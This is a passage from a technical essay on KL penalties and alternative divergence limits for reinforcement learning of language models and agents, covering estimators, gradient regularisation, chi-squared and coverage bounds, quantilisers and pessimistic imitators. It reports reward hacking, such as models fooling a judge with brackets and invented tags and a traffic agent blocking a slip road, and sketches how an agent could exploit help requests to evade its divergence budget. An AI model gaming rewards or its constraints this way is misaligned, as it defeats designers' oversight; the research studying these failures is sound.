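Shah and colleagues give the gradient for each combination. For a single choice, when the samples come from the current policy, these gradients match those of the following divergences.

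| Estimator and position | What training reduces, on average | Training in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | KL(π‖π₀), as intended | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | KL(π‖π₀) − KL(π₀‖π) | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | KL(π₀‖π), the reverse direction | Stable |

The last row matters most in practice. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a popular method that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. According to *SeRL* (2025), GRPO puts K3 in the loss, while two alternatives, RLOO and Reinforce++, put K1 in the reward.

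Using K3 in the loss removes the property that makes KL divergence attractive for safety, which is that it penalises an action more heavily the rarer the action is under π₀. Suppose an action has a probability p of one in a million under π₀ and earns 1 more than the alternative, and β is 0.1. With the intended penalty, the best policy takes the action 2.2% of the time. With K3 in the loss, let q be the action's current probability. The reward pushes the action's log odds up at a rate of q(1−q), while K3 pulls them down at a rate of 0.1·(q−p). These rates balance when q is about 0.9, so the agent takes the action about 90% of the time. It would still do so if the action were a million times rarer under π₀.

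Using K3 in the reward causes a different problem. If π₀ gives two actions equal probability and the policy gives one slightly more, the estimated penalty pushes the policy further towards that action. This could explain the collapse that Shah and colleagues observed.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Putting the K1 estimator of the KL divergence in the loss should have been equivalent to using no penalty, since its average gradient is zero, but it still adds noise. Qwen became unstable at two of the four values of β they tried, and Llama at three. They report that the configuration with the correct gradient performed better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task.

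The best estimator can depend on the kind of model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studies language models that generate text by gradually refining it instead of writing one token after another. K3 caused sudden gradient spikes in these models. Training was smooth with a third estimator, K2 (half the squared log ratio), which also has the correct gradient.

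Many large training systems also learn from text from a slightly older version of the policy, which lets generation and training run at the same time. None of the four combinations in the table has the correct gradient in that case, but Shah and colleagues found that KL regularisation could still make such training more stable.

### Reference resets and gradient regularisation

Researchers have also applied reference resets to language models. These periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, as GARDO does for image generators. If each round reaches its optimum, resets are equivalent to lowering the penalty. The first round multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), the second multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again, and after i rounds the policy is the same as a single round with a penalty of β/i would produce.

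Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resets did more than this in practice. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, again with a larger reward model in place of people. With a fixed reference, a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the human-written ones 62.2% of the time. With resets, they won 78.1% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a model nearly three times as large with a fixed reference. Lowering β while keeping the reference fixed did not match this result. Resets did not help the largest Qwen model in the comparison, which won 82.5% of the time without them and 82.0% with them.

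Ackermann and colleagues attribute the improvement to the size of the gradient. After each reset the gradient rose sharply, then shrank once the reward had levelled off. As it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's text. A small gradient tends to go with a flat region, where small changes to the policy's parameters barely affect the reward.

The argument for preferring flat regions assumes that similar answers have similar true rewards. Suppose the true rewards of two nearly identical answers differ by at most 0.5, but the reward model scores them 2 points apart. The usual formula for converting scores to preferences then predicts that people would prefer the higher-scoring one 88% of the time, when the true figure is at most 62%. Sharp peaks in the reward therefore indicate errors. The proof applies to continuous actions with normally distributed noise, so it doesn't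 directly cover language models, which output discrete tokens. It also doesn't rule out a flat region where the reward is wrong throughout.

Ackermann and colleagues then replaced the KL penalty with one on the squared size of the gradient, a method called gradient regularisation. They compared it with a KL penalty and with no regularisation. The first two rows of the table give win rates for general instructions, judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. The other rows give accuracy on grade-school mathematics, where the reward came from either a fixed rule or a language model grading the answers.

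| Task and model size | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths with a rule, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Maths with a rule, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Maths with a model as judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Maths with a model as judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

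Without regularisation, models learned to fool the judge by writing large numbers of brackets and invented formatting tags. In the last row, this reduced accuracy from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage, but when the reward was a fixed rule, the penalty either made little difference or lowered accuracy.

The first two rows conflict with the idea that a KL penalty is only a form of early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues had already stopped each of those runs early, based on its win rate during training, and the penalty still added 6 to 9 percentage points. The choice of algorithm may explain why Gao and colleagues found otherwise. They used PPO, which limits how quickly the policy changes even without a KL penalty. The algorithm in the newer experiments made one update per batch and had no such limit. The older result may therefore hold only when something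 other than the penalty already provides one.

Gradient regularisation does not limit how far a policy can move from its reference, so it does not bound rare disasters as staying close to a trusted reference policy does. It may make reward errors less likely, but a developer who replaces the KL penalty with it trades a formal guarantee for better measured performance.

### Which recipes still use the penalty

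Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two language models released in 2025, left out the KL penalty when training on tasks with rule-based rewards, which allows the model to move further from its starting point. They also note that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance. The developers of Kimi, another 2025 model, kept the penalty because it made training more stable. Liu and colleagues, who proposed reference resets for language models in 2025, also kept it, but reset the reference model to stop the KL term from outweighing the reward.

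The results with rule-based and model-based judges suggest why developers might differ on whether to use a KL penalty. A rule that checks a final answer is harder to fool than a learned judge, so there is less need for the penalty, though the verifier errors discussed earlier show that rules can fail too. A developer might also omit the penalty when training a model on mathematics and restore it when training the same model on human preferences.

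Cohen and colleagues wrote in a 2024 preprint that all current cutting-edge language models were agents with KL regularisation towards a purely predictive base policy, and they kept that sentence in the abstract of the conference version, published in July 2025. The claim is too broad as a description of practice since then. GLM-4.5 and Olmo are counterexamples for at least one stage of training, if they count as cutting-edge. Training with reference resets is also an exception, because after the first reset the reference policy has already been trained on the reward and so is not purely predictive. Several companies keep their training recipes secret, so the claim can't be checked for every leading model.

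This weakens the case that the universal-prior theorem describes how current models are trained, but gives no reason to think those models are safer. The theorem concerns dangerous policies that fit within a KL limit, and removing the limit keeps all of those policies available and adds others.

### Separating the explanations

Overoptimisation could result from reward errors that tend to occur where utility is low, from heavy-tailed errors, or from an agent amplifying simple behaviour. These explanations are compatible, since an agent might choose a simple behaviour both because it requires little KL divergence and because the reward model overrates it. Experiments can show how much each contributes.

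Heavy tails can't explain two of the failures above, because the rewards were bounded. The student's replies in the Mixtral experiment received rewards between 0 and 1, and the mathematics judge gave scores from 1 to 5. In both cases the agent found behaviour that scored too highly within the reward's ordinary range.

The curves from 2022 are also evidence against heavy tails. A normally distributed reward grows roughly in proportion to √KL under best-of-n, so increasing n from 1,000 to 60,000 should raise the gain in proxy score by about 30%. With the x⁻³ tail from the earlier examples, the score would nearly quadruple. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL, although a straight line did not fit the best-of-n scores well. The direct measurements of ordinary reward models described earlier also showed mostly light tails.

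A more decisive test would be to cap the proxy reward at the highest score among, say, 10,000 ordinary answers and repeat the training. If utility still fell by as much, extreme scores could not be the cause. If the decline disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because the cap would also remove high scores on text that the reference policy almost never writes.

Gao and colleagues' method could test for dependent errors, because the gold model supplies a true utility for every text. Researchers could sample many answers from the reference policy, subtract the gold score from the proxy score, and check whether answers with larger errors have lower gold scores. There is already some indirect evidence of dependence, since the gold score fell even under best-of-n, which would not have happened if errors and gold scores were independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues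 attribute the fall mainly to features such as length, which may correlate with quality in ordinary answers but not in extreme ones.

Researchers could test the role of simplicity by equally rewarding two behaviours that the reference policy is equally unlikely to start. One could be as repetitive as silence, while the other would require a different and unpredictable choice at every turn. If Cohen and colleagues are right, the divergence needed for the repetitive behaviour should level off as the conversation gets longer, while the divergence needed for the unpredictable one keeps growing. An agent with a tight limit on total KL divergence over the episode should then choose the repetitive behaviour, and should prefer it more strongly in longer episodes. If it chose both equally often in long episodes, simplicity would be a poor explanation for what the Mixtral agents did.

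## Other ways of measuring distance from the reference policy

Catastrophic Goodhart depends on the KL divergence penalising a rare action only in proportion to the logarithm of its rarity. Measures that penalise rare actions more heavily can prevent it in many cases. Some other measures do worse than the KL divergence, and no measure corrects a reference policy that misrepresents the people it imitates.

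### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the distance is 0.05, the two probabilities of any event differ by at most five percentage points.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the best policy under a limit on total variation distance raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the reward. This holds even if the reference policy is the trusted policy itself. To see why, suppose a policy within the limit gives some other action more than its reference probability. Moving a little probability from a trajectory containing that action to a trajectory of optimal actions keeps the policy within the limit, because taking the probability away reduces the distance from the reference by at least as much as adding it elsewhere can increase it. The change also earns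 more reward, so the original policy was not the best one.

Designers usually add a limit because they fear reward-optimal behaviour, but this limit makes the agent use its whole allowance on that behaviour. Suppose the payments staff can respond in three ways to a transfer that has not had a fraud check. The last column of the table uses a KL penalty with β = 1.95, which moves the same five percentage points away from refusal.

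| Response | Reward | Trusted policy | Best policy with total variation limited to 0.05 | Best policy with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Refer to a manager | 0.9 | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Approve | 1 | 0.0001% | 5% | 0.00016% |

Approving earns slightly more than referring, so under the total variation limit the agent approves 50,000 times as often as the staff do. Under the KL penalty, it mostly makes more referrals, because the staff already make them. If the staff never approved such a transfer, the total variation limit would still let the agent approve 5% of the time, but any approval would make the KL divergence infinite.

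Cohen and colleagues conclude that metrics other than KL divergence "behave much worse". That claim is too strong for total variation at some settings. Under a total variation limit of 0.05, no event's probability can rise by more than five percentage points, while a KL budget of 10 nats lets a one-in-a-million event reach a probability of 76%. A small enough KL budget also limits total variation, which by Pinsker's inequality is at most √(KL/2). For example, a KL budget of 0.005 nats keeps total variation at or below 0.05.

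### Chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, where the KL divergence averages its logarithm:

χ²(π‖π₀) = E[π(y)/π₀(y)] − 1 = Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y),

where E is the average over what π does. If π always takes an action that π₀ takes once in a million times, the KL divergence is 13.8 nats and χ² is 999,999.

A limit on χ² bounds how far the average of any quantity f can move. Let m and σ be the mean and standard deviation of f under π₀. The change in the mean is

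E_π[f] − m = Σ (π − π₀)·(f − m) = Σ [√π₀·(f − m)] · [(π − π₀)/√π₀].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. Here the sums of squares are σ² and χ², so

E_π[f] − m ≤ σ·√χ².

The χ² bound requires only that the reward error have a finite variance, whereas the KL bound requires a finite exponential moment. The reward error with an x⁻³ tail has a finite variance (σ = 0.87). The earlier policy change, which raised the average error by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, has a χ² divergence of about a million.

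| Threshold | Rise in mean reward | KL, in nats | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.9 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 15.0 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 15.0 | 0.02 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

As errors become rarer and larger, the KL divergence shrinks and χ² grows. A χ² limit of 0.02 would cap the rise in mean reward at 0.12, whatever threshold the agent chose.

The protection against catastrophic Goodhart disappears when the variance is infinite. If P(X > x) = x^(−1.5) for x ≥ 1, the mean is 3 but the variance is infinite. An agent that raises the chance of an error above 100 million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁷ adds 30 to its average reward at a χ² of only 0.01, and it can get the same gain at an arbitrarily small χ² by choosing rarer errors.

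If a bad event has probability p under π₀, the same bound limits its probability under π to p + √(p(1−p)·χ²). With χ² limited to 1, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under π₀ can reach 0.1% under π, and a one-in-a-trillion event can reach 0.0001%. Under a KL budget of 10 nats, the same million-fold reduction in the event's probability under π₀ only halved the limit.

A χ² penalty also reacts less violently to errors in the reward. The policy that maximises E[r] − β·χ² is

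π(y) = π₀(y)·max(0, (r(y) − a)/(2β)),

where the constant a makes the probabilities add up to one. Probability now grows linearly with reward instead of exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no action becomes more than 1 + 1/(2β) times as likely as under π₀. At β = 0.1, this holds a one-in-a-million event to six in a million, and halving β raises the limit to eleven in a million. With a KL penalty, halving β from 0.1 raised the limit from 2.2% to 99.8%. The two coefficients have different units, so their sizes aren't comparable, but the effect of halving them is.

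This strictness applies to rare successes too. It also makes χ² hard to use over long texts, because 1 + χ² is always at least e raised to the KL divergence. The mild change of style that added 200 nats to a reply would have a χ² of at least 10⁸⁶. A designer would have to either forbid the change or set a limit too loose to prevent much harm.

### Proxies that correlate with true utility

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the χ² divergence to guarantee improvement in true utility. They start from how designers choose a proxy reward. In a traffic simulation where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, a designer might reward high average speed because, under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. An agent trained on this reward blocked the slip road, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely but the cars waiting to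 join it never reached their destinations.

One definition of reward hacking applies only to correlated proxies, which are rewards that correlate positively with true utility across the states and actions the reference policy visits. An agent trained on such a proxy is reward hacking if it achieves lower true utility than the reference policy. The proxy can be arbitrarily wrong about states and actions the reference policy never visits. The definition excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies, such as true utility with its sign reversed.

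Let c be the correlation, and measure the gains in proxy reward and true utility in standard deviations under the reference policy. Their theorem states that

gain in utility ≥ (1/c)·[ gain in proxy − √((1 − c²)·χ²) ].

The proof applies the χ² bound to R − cV, where R and V are the proxy and the utility, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference. R − cV then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 + c² − 2c·c = 1 − c², so its average under the new policy is at most √((1 − c²)·χ²). Rearranging gives the theorem.

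Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the agent raises its proxy reward by one standard deviation. At a χ² of 1, utility must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. At a χ² of 4, the bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so utility could fall.

The guarantee is harder to obtain when the correlation is weak. The proxy can rise by at most √χ², and the bound is positive only if the agent achieves more than a fraction √(1 − c²) of that maximum, which is 60% for a correlation of 0.8 and 95% for 0.3. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for every correlation below 1 there are environments in which the agent could improve both the proxy and the utility, but the bound never rises above zero. In their examples, much of the proxy's variation comes from states that the agent can't influence. Something similar could happen with a language model if easy prompts produced both higher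 scores and better answers, because the overall correlation would be positive even if the reward model ranked the answers to each prompt badly.

An agent that maximises the bound still can't end up worse than the reference policy, because copying the reference gives a bound of zero. Designers need to know the correlation to use this guarantee, and they can only measure it by assessing true utility on a sample of ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a learned reward model's mean squared error on such a sample is at most 20% of the variance of true utility, the correlation is at least 0.8.

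### Comparing actions and comparing consequences

The divergence in the theorem compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure records how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers should penalise differences in occupancy, because small changes in an agent's actions can lead it into very different states.

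For example, suppose an agent starts in a safe state, and at each step the reference policy has a 1% chance of taking an action that leads permanently to a bad state. A new policy raises this chance to 2%. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, the share of time in the bad state rises from 50% to 66%. The average divergence between the policies' actions is 0.0013 nats per step, but the KL divergence between their occupancy measures is 0.058 nats, about 44 times as large.

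They prove that, for a broad class of divergences, no penalty on the average divergence between actions can guarantee an improvement in true utility, however the divergence is scaled. Their counterexample resembles this one, with a horizon long enough to make the average as small as needed.

The result depends on averaging. In the example, the discounted sum of the action divergences is 0.13 nats, more than the occupancy divergence. This is true in general for KL divergence, because an occupancy measure describes the state and action at only one randomly chosen time and so discards information about the rest of the trajectory. A limit on the discounted sum therefore also limits the occupancy divergence. The theorem is another reason to limit the total instead of the average per step, as Cohen and colleagues recommend for language models.

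For language models, the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the KL divergence between whole replies, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ once models hold long conversations or use tools. That depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the complete history, the environment's probabilities cancel and the discounted total still equals the occupancy divergence. The two differ when the state is a summary that many histories can produce, such as a patient's current glucose level.

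An agent can't calculate its occupancy measure directly in a complex environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. The network's output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures, and they use this estimate to adjust the reward. They call this method occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO).

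They tested it in five environments, including the traffic simulation. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns, and in an insulin simulation it prioritised saving money on insulin. In a small grid world, a robot had to water tomatoes but also earned proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that made every plant look watered. In the fifth environment, a small reward model supplied the proxy reward for training a language model, and a larger one supplied the true utility. The table gives the median true utility over five runs (higher is better).

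| Environment | Reference policy | No regularisation | KL between actions | χ² between occupancy measures | Trained on true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, in thousands | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin, in thousands | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
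| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tried |

Every kind of regularisation prevented the collapse seen without it. In the insulin simulation, penalising differences from the reference policy's actions never improved on the reference. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its actions, but left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

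Most of the improvement there came from comparing occupancy measures, since KL divergence between them scored −48.9, almost as good as χ². The choice of divergence mattered more in the tomato world, where KL on occupancy reached only 6.86. For the pandemic, KL on the states alone did best, at −10.24. For the language model, the advantage of χ² over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs. These results support comparing occupancy more strongly than they support replacing KL with χ².

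For each method, the table shows the result with the coefficient that achieved the highest true utility. A designer who can't observe true utility couldn't choose the coefficient this way and might get worse results.

### Optimising for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the same definition and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable utility function with the given correlation. They derive the exact worst case. Utility can be split into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder W that is uncorrelated with it:

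V = c·R + √(1 − c²)·W.

An adversary can choose W freely as long as it is uncorrelated with R and has a variance of 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared changes in the means of R and W add up to at most χ². If the proxy rises by g, the adversary can lower the mean of W by at most √(χ² − g²), so utility rises by at least

c·g − √(1 − c²)·√(χ² − g²).

With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the two guarantees compare as follows.

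| χ² | Guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

The exact formula guarantees a larger improvement, especially when the agent raises the proxy efficiently. It doesn't guarantee improvement in any additional cases, because both expressions are positive exactly when g exceeds √((1 − c²)·χ²).

Liu and colleagues also found a practical fault in ORPO. In principle, the penalty becomes infinite when an agent visits a state the reference policy never visits. Some trained policies visited such states anyway, because the network estimating the ratio had received too few updates to detect them. Training that network for longer reduced these visits and improved worst-case performance. In the pandemic and insulin simulations, the network detected no such states for any policy, though the researchers acknowledge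 that it may have missed rare ones. A χ² penalty built on estimates is risky because it relies most on the ratio where there is least data.

Across the environments, their method had the best worst-case utility and remained competitive on true utility. The worst-case result is partly expected, since the method trains on the worst case. They also ran a more informative test, evaluating the traffic and pandemic policies on 1,000 randomly chosen utility functions at each of several correlations. Their policies had higher and steadier averages over a wide range of correlations. They chose the correlation for training by its worst-case result, which doesn't require access to true utility. The chosen correlation ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

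A variant assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and braking, and reports the weights that would hurt the policy most. This can help a designer find the proxy's weak points. The variant's advantage shrank when true utility depended on a feature missing from the list.

### Coverage in preference data

The same divergence measures how well a fixed dataset supports a new policy. In offline preference training, people compare pairs of answers sampled from the reference policy, and nobody collects further comparisons as the policy changes. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the resulting overoptimisation is avoidable, because it happens when existing algorithms use the data badly and not because the data contain too little information.

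Their analysis uses the coverage coefficient of a policy π,

C = E[π(y)/π₀(y)],

which is 1 + χ². Suppose the reference policy writes one answer to a prompt 1% of the time and another once in a million times. A policy that always gives the first answer has a coverage coefficient of 100, and one that always gives the second has a coefficient of a million. A dataset of 10,000 pairs for this prompt would contain about 200 copies of the first answer and would probably contain none of the second.

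Coverage limits the reward model's error under π. By Cauchy–Schwarz again, the average size of that error is at most √(C·M), where M is the model's mean squared error under the reference policy. If M is 0.0001, the average error is at most 0.1 for the policy that gives the first answer. For the other policy the bound is 10, which is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

KL divergence barely distinguishes these cases. The KL penalty is 4.6β for always giving the first answer and 13.8β for always giving the second, only three times as much, although there is 10,000 times less evidence for the second. If β is small enough to let the agent learn from the 200 copies, a modest error in the reward for the unseen answer can outweigh its penalty. Raising β enough to prevent this means the agent learns little from the answers the data do cover.

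Huang and colleagues propose χ²-preference optimisation, a one-line change to DPO that penalises a mixture of KL and χ² divergence, β·(KL + χ²/2). At the optimum, an answer's reward equals, up to a constant, β times the sum of the probability ratio and its logarithm. The method uses this sum where DPO uses only the logarithm.

They guarantee that the amount of data needed to match a given policy depends only on how well the data cover that policy. The trained policy is therefore competitive with the best policy that the data cover well, and is never much worse than the reference. For standard algorithms, the amount of data needed typically depends on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy the model could represent, although the proof they cite for PPO and DPO concerns a simplified class of policies.

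The guarantee assumes that a bounded reward explains people's choices through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one answer to another are e raised to the difference in their rewards. Some preferences don't fit any such reward, for example when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that, for general preferences, no algorithm can have a guarantee based only on the coverage of one policy. Even when the model fits, the reward describes only what the labellers choose, so if they prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the agent learns that preference more accurately with more coverage.

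### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes limiting the ratio of each action's probability to its probability under the reference policy, which is stricter than limiting KL. A quantiliser ranks the reference policy's possible actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from those actions in proportion to their probability under the reference policy. Each action it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely, and every other action gets probability zero.

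A quantiliser's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the reference policy, for any cost that is never negative. This is because the quantiliser's probability π(y) is never more than 1/q times the reference probability π₀(y), so the sum of π(y)·cost(y) is at most 1/q times the sum of π₀(y)·cost(y). The cost can be unbounded and have infinite variance, and designers don't have to specify it.

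For example, suppose the payments staff choose equally among 1,000 ways of organising a day's work, and three of them each lead to a fraud loss of £1,000. The staff's expected loss is £3 a day. A quantiliser with q = 1% chooses at random among the ten plans with the highest proxy reward. In the worst case, all three harmful plans are among the ten, and the expected loss is £300 a day, 100 times the staff's. With q = 10%, the expected loss is at most £30 a day. An agent that maximised the proxy could choose a harmful plan every day and lose £1,000 each time.

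A quantiliser with q = 1% can also be used to compare the four measures. Each limit in the table is just loose enough to permit this quantiliser, and the table shows what other policies that limit would allow.

| Limit | Value that permits the quantiliser | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million event | Highest mean of the reward with an x⁻³ tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.99 | 99% | No limit |
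| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 38% | No limit |
| χ² divergence | 99 | 1% | At most 10.1 |
| Probability ratio | 100 | 0.01% | 7.0 |

Best-of-N sampling also caps the ratio, at N, so its expected cost is at most N times the reference policy's.

The cap on the probability ratio has to apply to the whole plan. If an agent quantilised separately at each of ten steps with q = 1%, it could make a sequence of actions 100¹⁰ times as likely, and the guarantee would be worthless. The cap also limits useful discoveries. A solution that the reference policy finds once in a million attempts can become no more common than one in 10,000. The cap also doesn't help against faults that are common under the reference policy. If that policy hacks its reward in 1% of cases and hacks score highest, a quantiliser with q = 1% hacks every time.

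### Errors in the imitation

All of these guarantees are relative to the reference policy, so they are only as good as the imitation. Still, a cap on the ratio makes the universal-prior theorem's exploit much harder. In the 1,000-bit illustration, a KL budget of 10 nats gave the agent about a 1.4% chance of switching to optimising. Capping the ratio at e¹⁰ instead would limit that chance to at most about 10⁻²⁹⁶.

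This helps only when the imitator assigns the bad behaviour a tiny probability. The imitator of the payments staff assigned approval a 1% probability in the first outage, so every limit in the table above would let the agent approve with certainty. Later approvals would then add no divergence, as under a KL limit.

Total variation has the advantage of obeying the triangle inequality. If the agent is within 0.05 of the imitator and the imitator is within 0.01 of the staff, the agent is within 0.06 of the staff. But the imitator's distance from the staff grows with the number of decisions, and a 1% error at each of 100 decisions brings it to 0.63.

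Designers could tighten the limit until even the imitator's mistakes stay rare. To hold the chance of approval at the start of the outage to 2%, they would need to cap the probability ratio at 2. On ordinary days, the agent could then at best choose at random from the better half of what the imitator already does.

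## Imitation that asks for help when unsure

Cohen and colleagues propose to repair the failure described by their universal-prior theorem with a different reference policy, an imitator that asks the demonstrator what to do when its models disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced this design. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its models' predictions, so a single model that predicts a bad action is enough to give that action some probability. The new imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models assigns it, so a single plausible model is enough to rule an action out.

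### The pessimistic imitator

The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior weight. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. For example, if α is 0.05 and three models have weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, the second is plausible because 9% is more than 0.05 × 99%, but the third is not because 1% is less than 0.05 × 100%. A smaller α admits more models, but the number of plausible models never exceeds 1/α.

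The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it:

ν_α(a|h) = min ν(a|h), over every plausible ν.

The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These minimums add up to less than 1 whenever the plausible models disagree, and the rest of the time the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. If one plausible model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.5, the imitator takes the first action 50% of the time, takes the second 30% of the time, and asks 20% of the time.

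In the payments staff example, the careful model has a weight of 99% and the lax model 1%. With α at 0.005, both are plausible when the fraud-checking system first goes offline. The careful model assigns zero probability to approval and the lax model assigns zero to refusal, so the imitator is certain to ask for help. With the ordinary Bayesian imitator, an agent could approve the transfer with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator.

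If an agent uses the pessimistic imitator as its reference policy, acting where the models disagree adds to its KL divergence. In the example with two actions, the agent can act every time with the least divergence by scaling 0.5 and 0.3 up to 0.625 and 0.375. Each probability is then 1/0.8 times the imitator's, so the divergence is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22 nats. A limit of 10 nats on the total divergence would allow about 45 such steps. During the outage, any action would have infinite divergence.

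Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act, and recommend that it ask for help when it declines. Designers can score an interrupted episode as zero, which encourages the agent to act whenever its budget allows.

### Why the limit now applies to the demonstrator

Let μ be the model that matches the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. If μ is among the plausible models, then any policy within KL divergence b of the pessimistic imitator is also within b of the demonstrator.

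The proof takes two lines. A minimum is never larger than any of the numbers it is taken over, so ν_α(a|h) ≤ μ(a|h) for every action and history. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result, so

ln( π(a|h)/ν_α(a|h) ) ≥ ln( π(a|h)/μ(a|h) ).

If we sum the inequality over the steps of a trajectory and average over trajectories drawn from π, we get KL(π‖ν_α) ≥ KL(π‖μ). The summed inequality holds on every trajectory before averaging, so the same argument works for a chi-squared limit or a cap on the probability ratio.

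If the demonstrator would never take an action, the pessimistic imitator gives that action zero probability, and no finite KL budget lets the agent take it. The universal-prior theorem relies on models that switch to reward-seeking after a new event. With the pessimistic imitator, these models can no longer loosen the constraint and can only make the imitator ask for help more often. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

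The result restores the guarantee that holds for a trusted reference policy, along with that guarantee's weaknesses. With a KL budget of 10 nats, the agent can still raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 76%, and it can still amplify the demonstrator's bad habits.

The guarantee also depends on which actions the imitator learns from. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator updates its weights only on actions that the demonstrator chose. The definition in Cohen and colleagues' 2024 preprint conditions on the whole history, which would include the agent's own actions. An agent could then make μ implausible by acting in ways that count as evidence against it. The repair therefore needs Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's update rule.

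Asking can also make an action more likely than it is under the demonstrator, because the demonstrator's choices add to the imitator's own. If the model with equal probabilities is the true one, the first action happens 50% + 20% × 50% = 60% of the time, compared with 50% under the demonstrator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda show that an imitator that asks with probability θ makes no action more than 1 + θ times as likely as it is under the demonstrator.

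A reward-seeking agent that could ask for help at will might exploit the fact that the divergence formula counts only the agent's own actions. Suppose the imitator and the demonstrator both give some action a probability of 1%. The agent could take that action itself 1% of the time and ask for help the other 99%. The demonstrator would then take the action in 1% of the cases where the agent asks, so the action would happen 1.99% of the time in total, but the formula would still give a divergence of zero. Designers could limit this by letting the agent ask only as often as the imitator would.

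### Choosing α

All of this requires the true model, μ, to stay plausible. If α is less than δ·w(μ), where w(μ) is the prior weight of μ, then μ stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof tracks the inverse of the posterior weight of the true model, μ. Each time the demonstrator takes an action a, this inverse weight is multiplied by ξ(a)/μ(a), where ξ is the ordinary Bayesian mixture. Averaged over the actions that μ takes, the ratio is at most 1, so the inverse weight never rises in expectation. The chance that it ever climbs from its starting value of 1/w(μ) to 1/α is therefore at most α/w(μ), for the same reason that a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying a stake by 100. μ is plausible as long as its weight stays above α.

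The required α can be extremely small. If the shortest program for the demonstrator is 1,000 bits long, the universal prior gives it a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. To keep the risk of losing the true model to 1%, α must be below about 10⁻³⁰³. The table shows the effect on Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's bound on asking, explained below, for a choice between two actions.

| Prior weight of the true model | α for a 1% risk of losing it | Bound on the sum of cubed asking probabilities |
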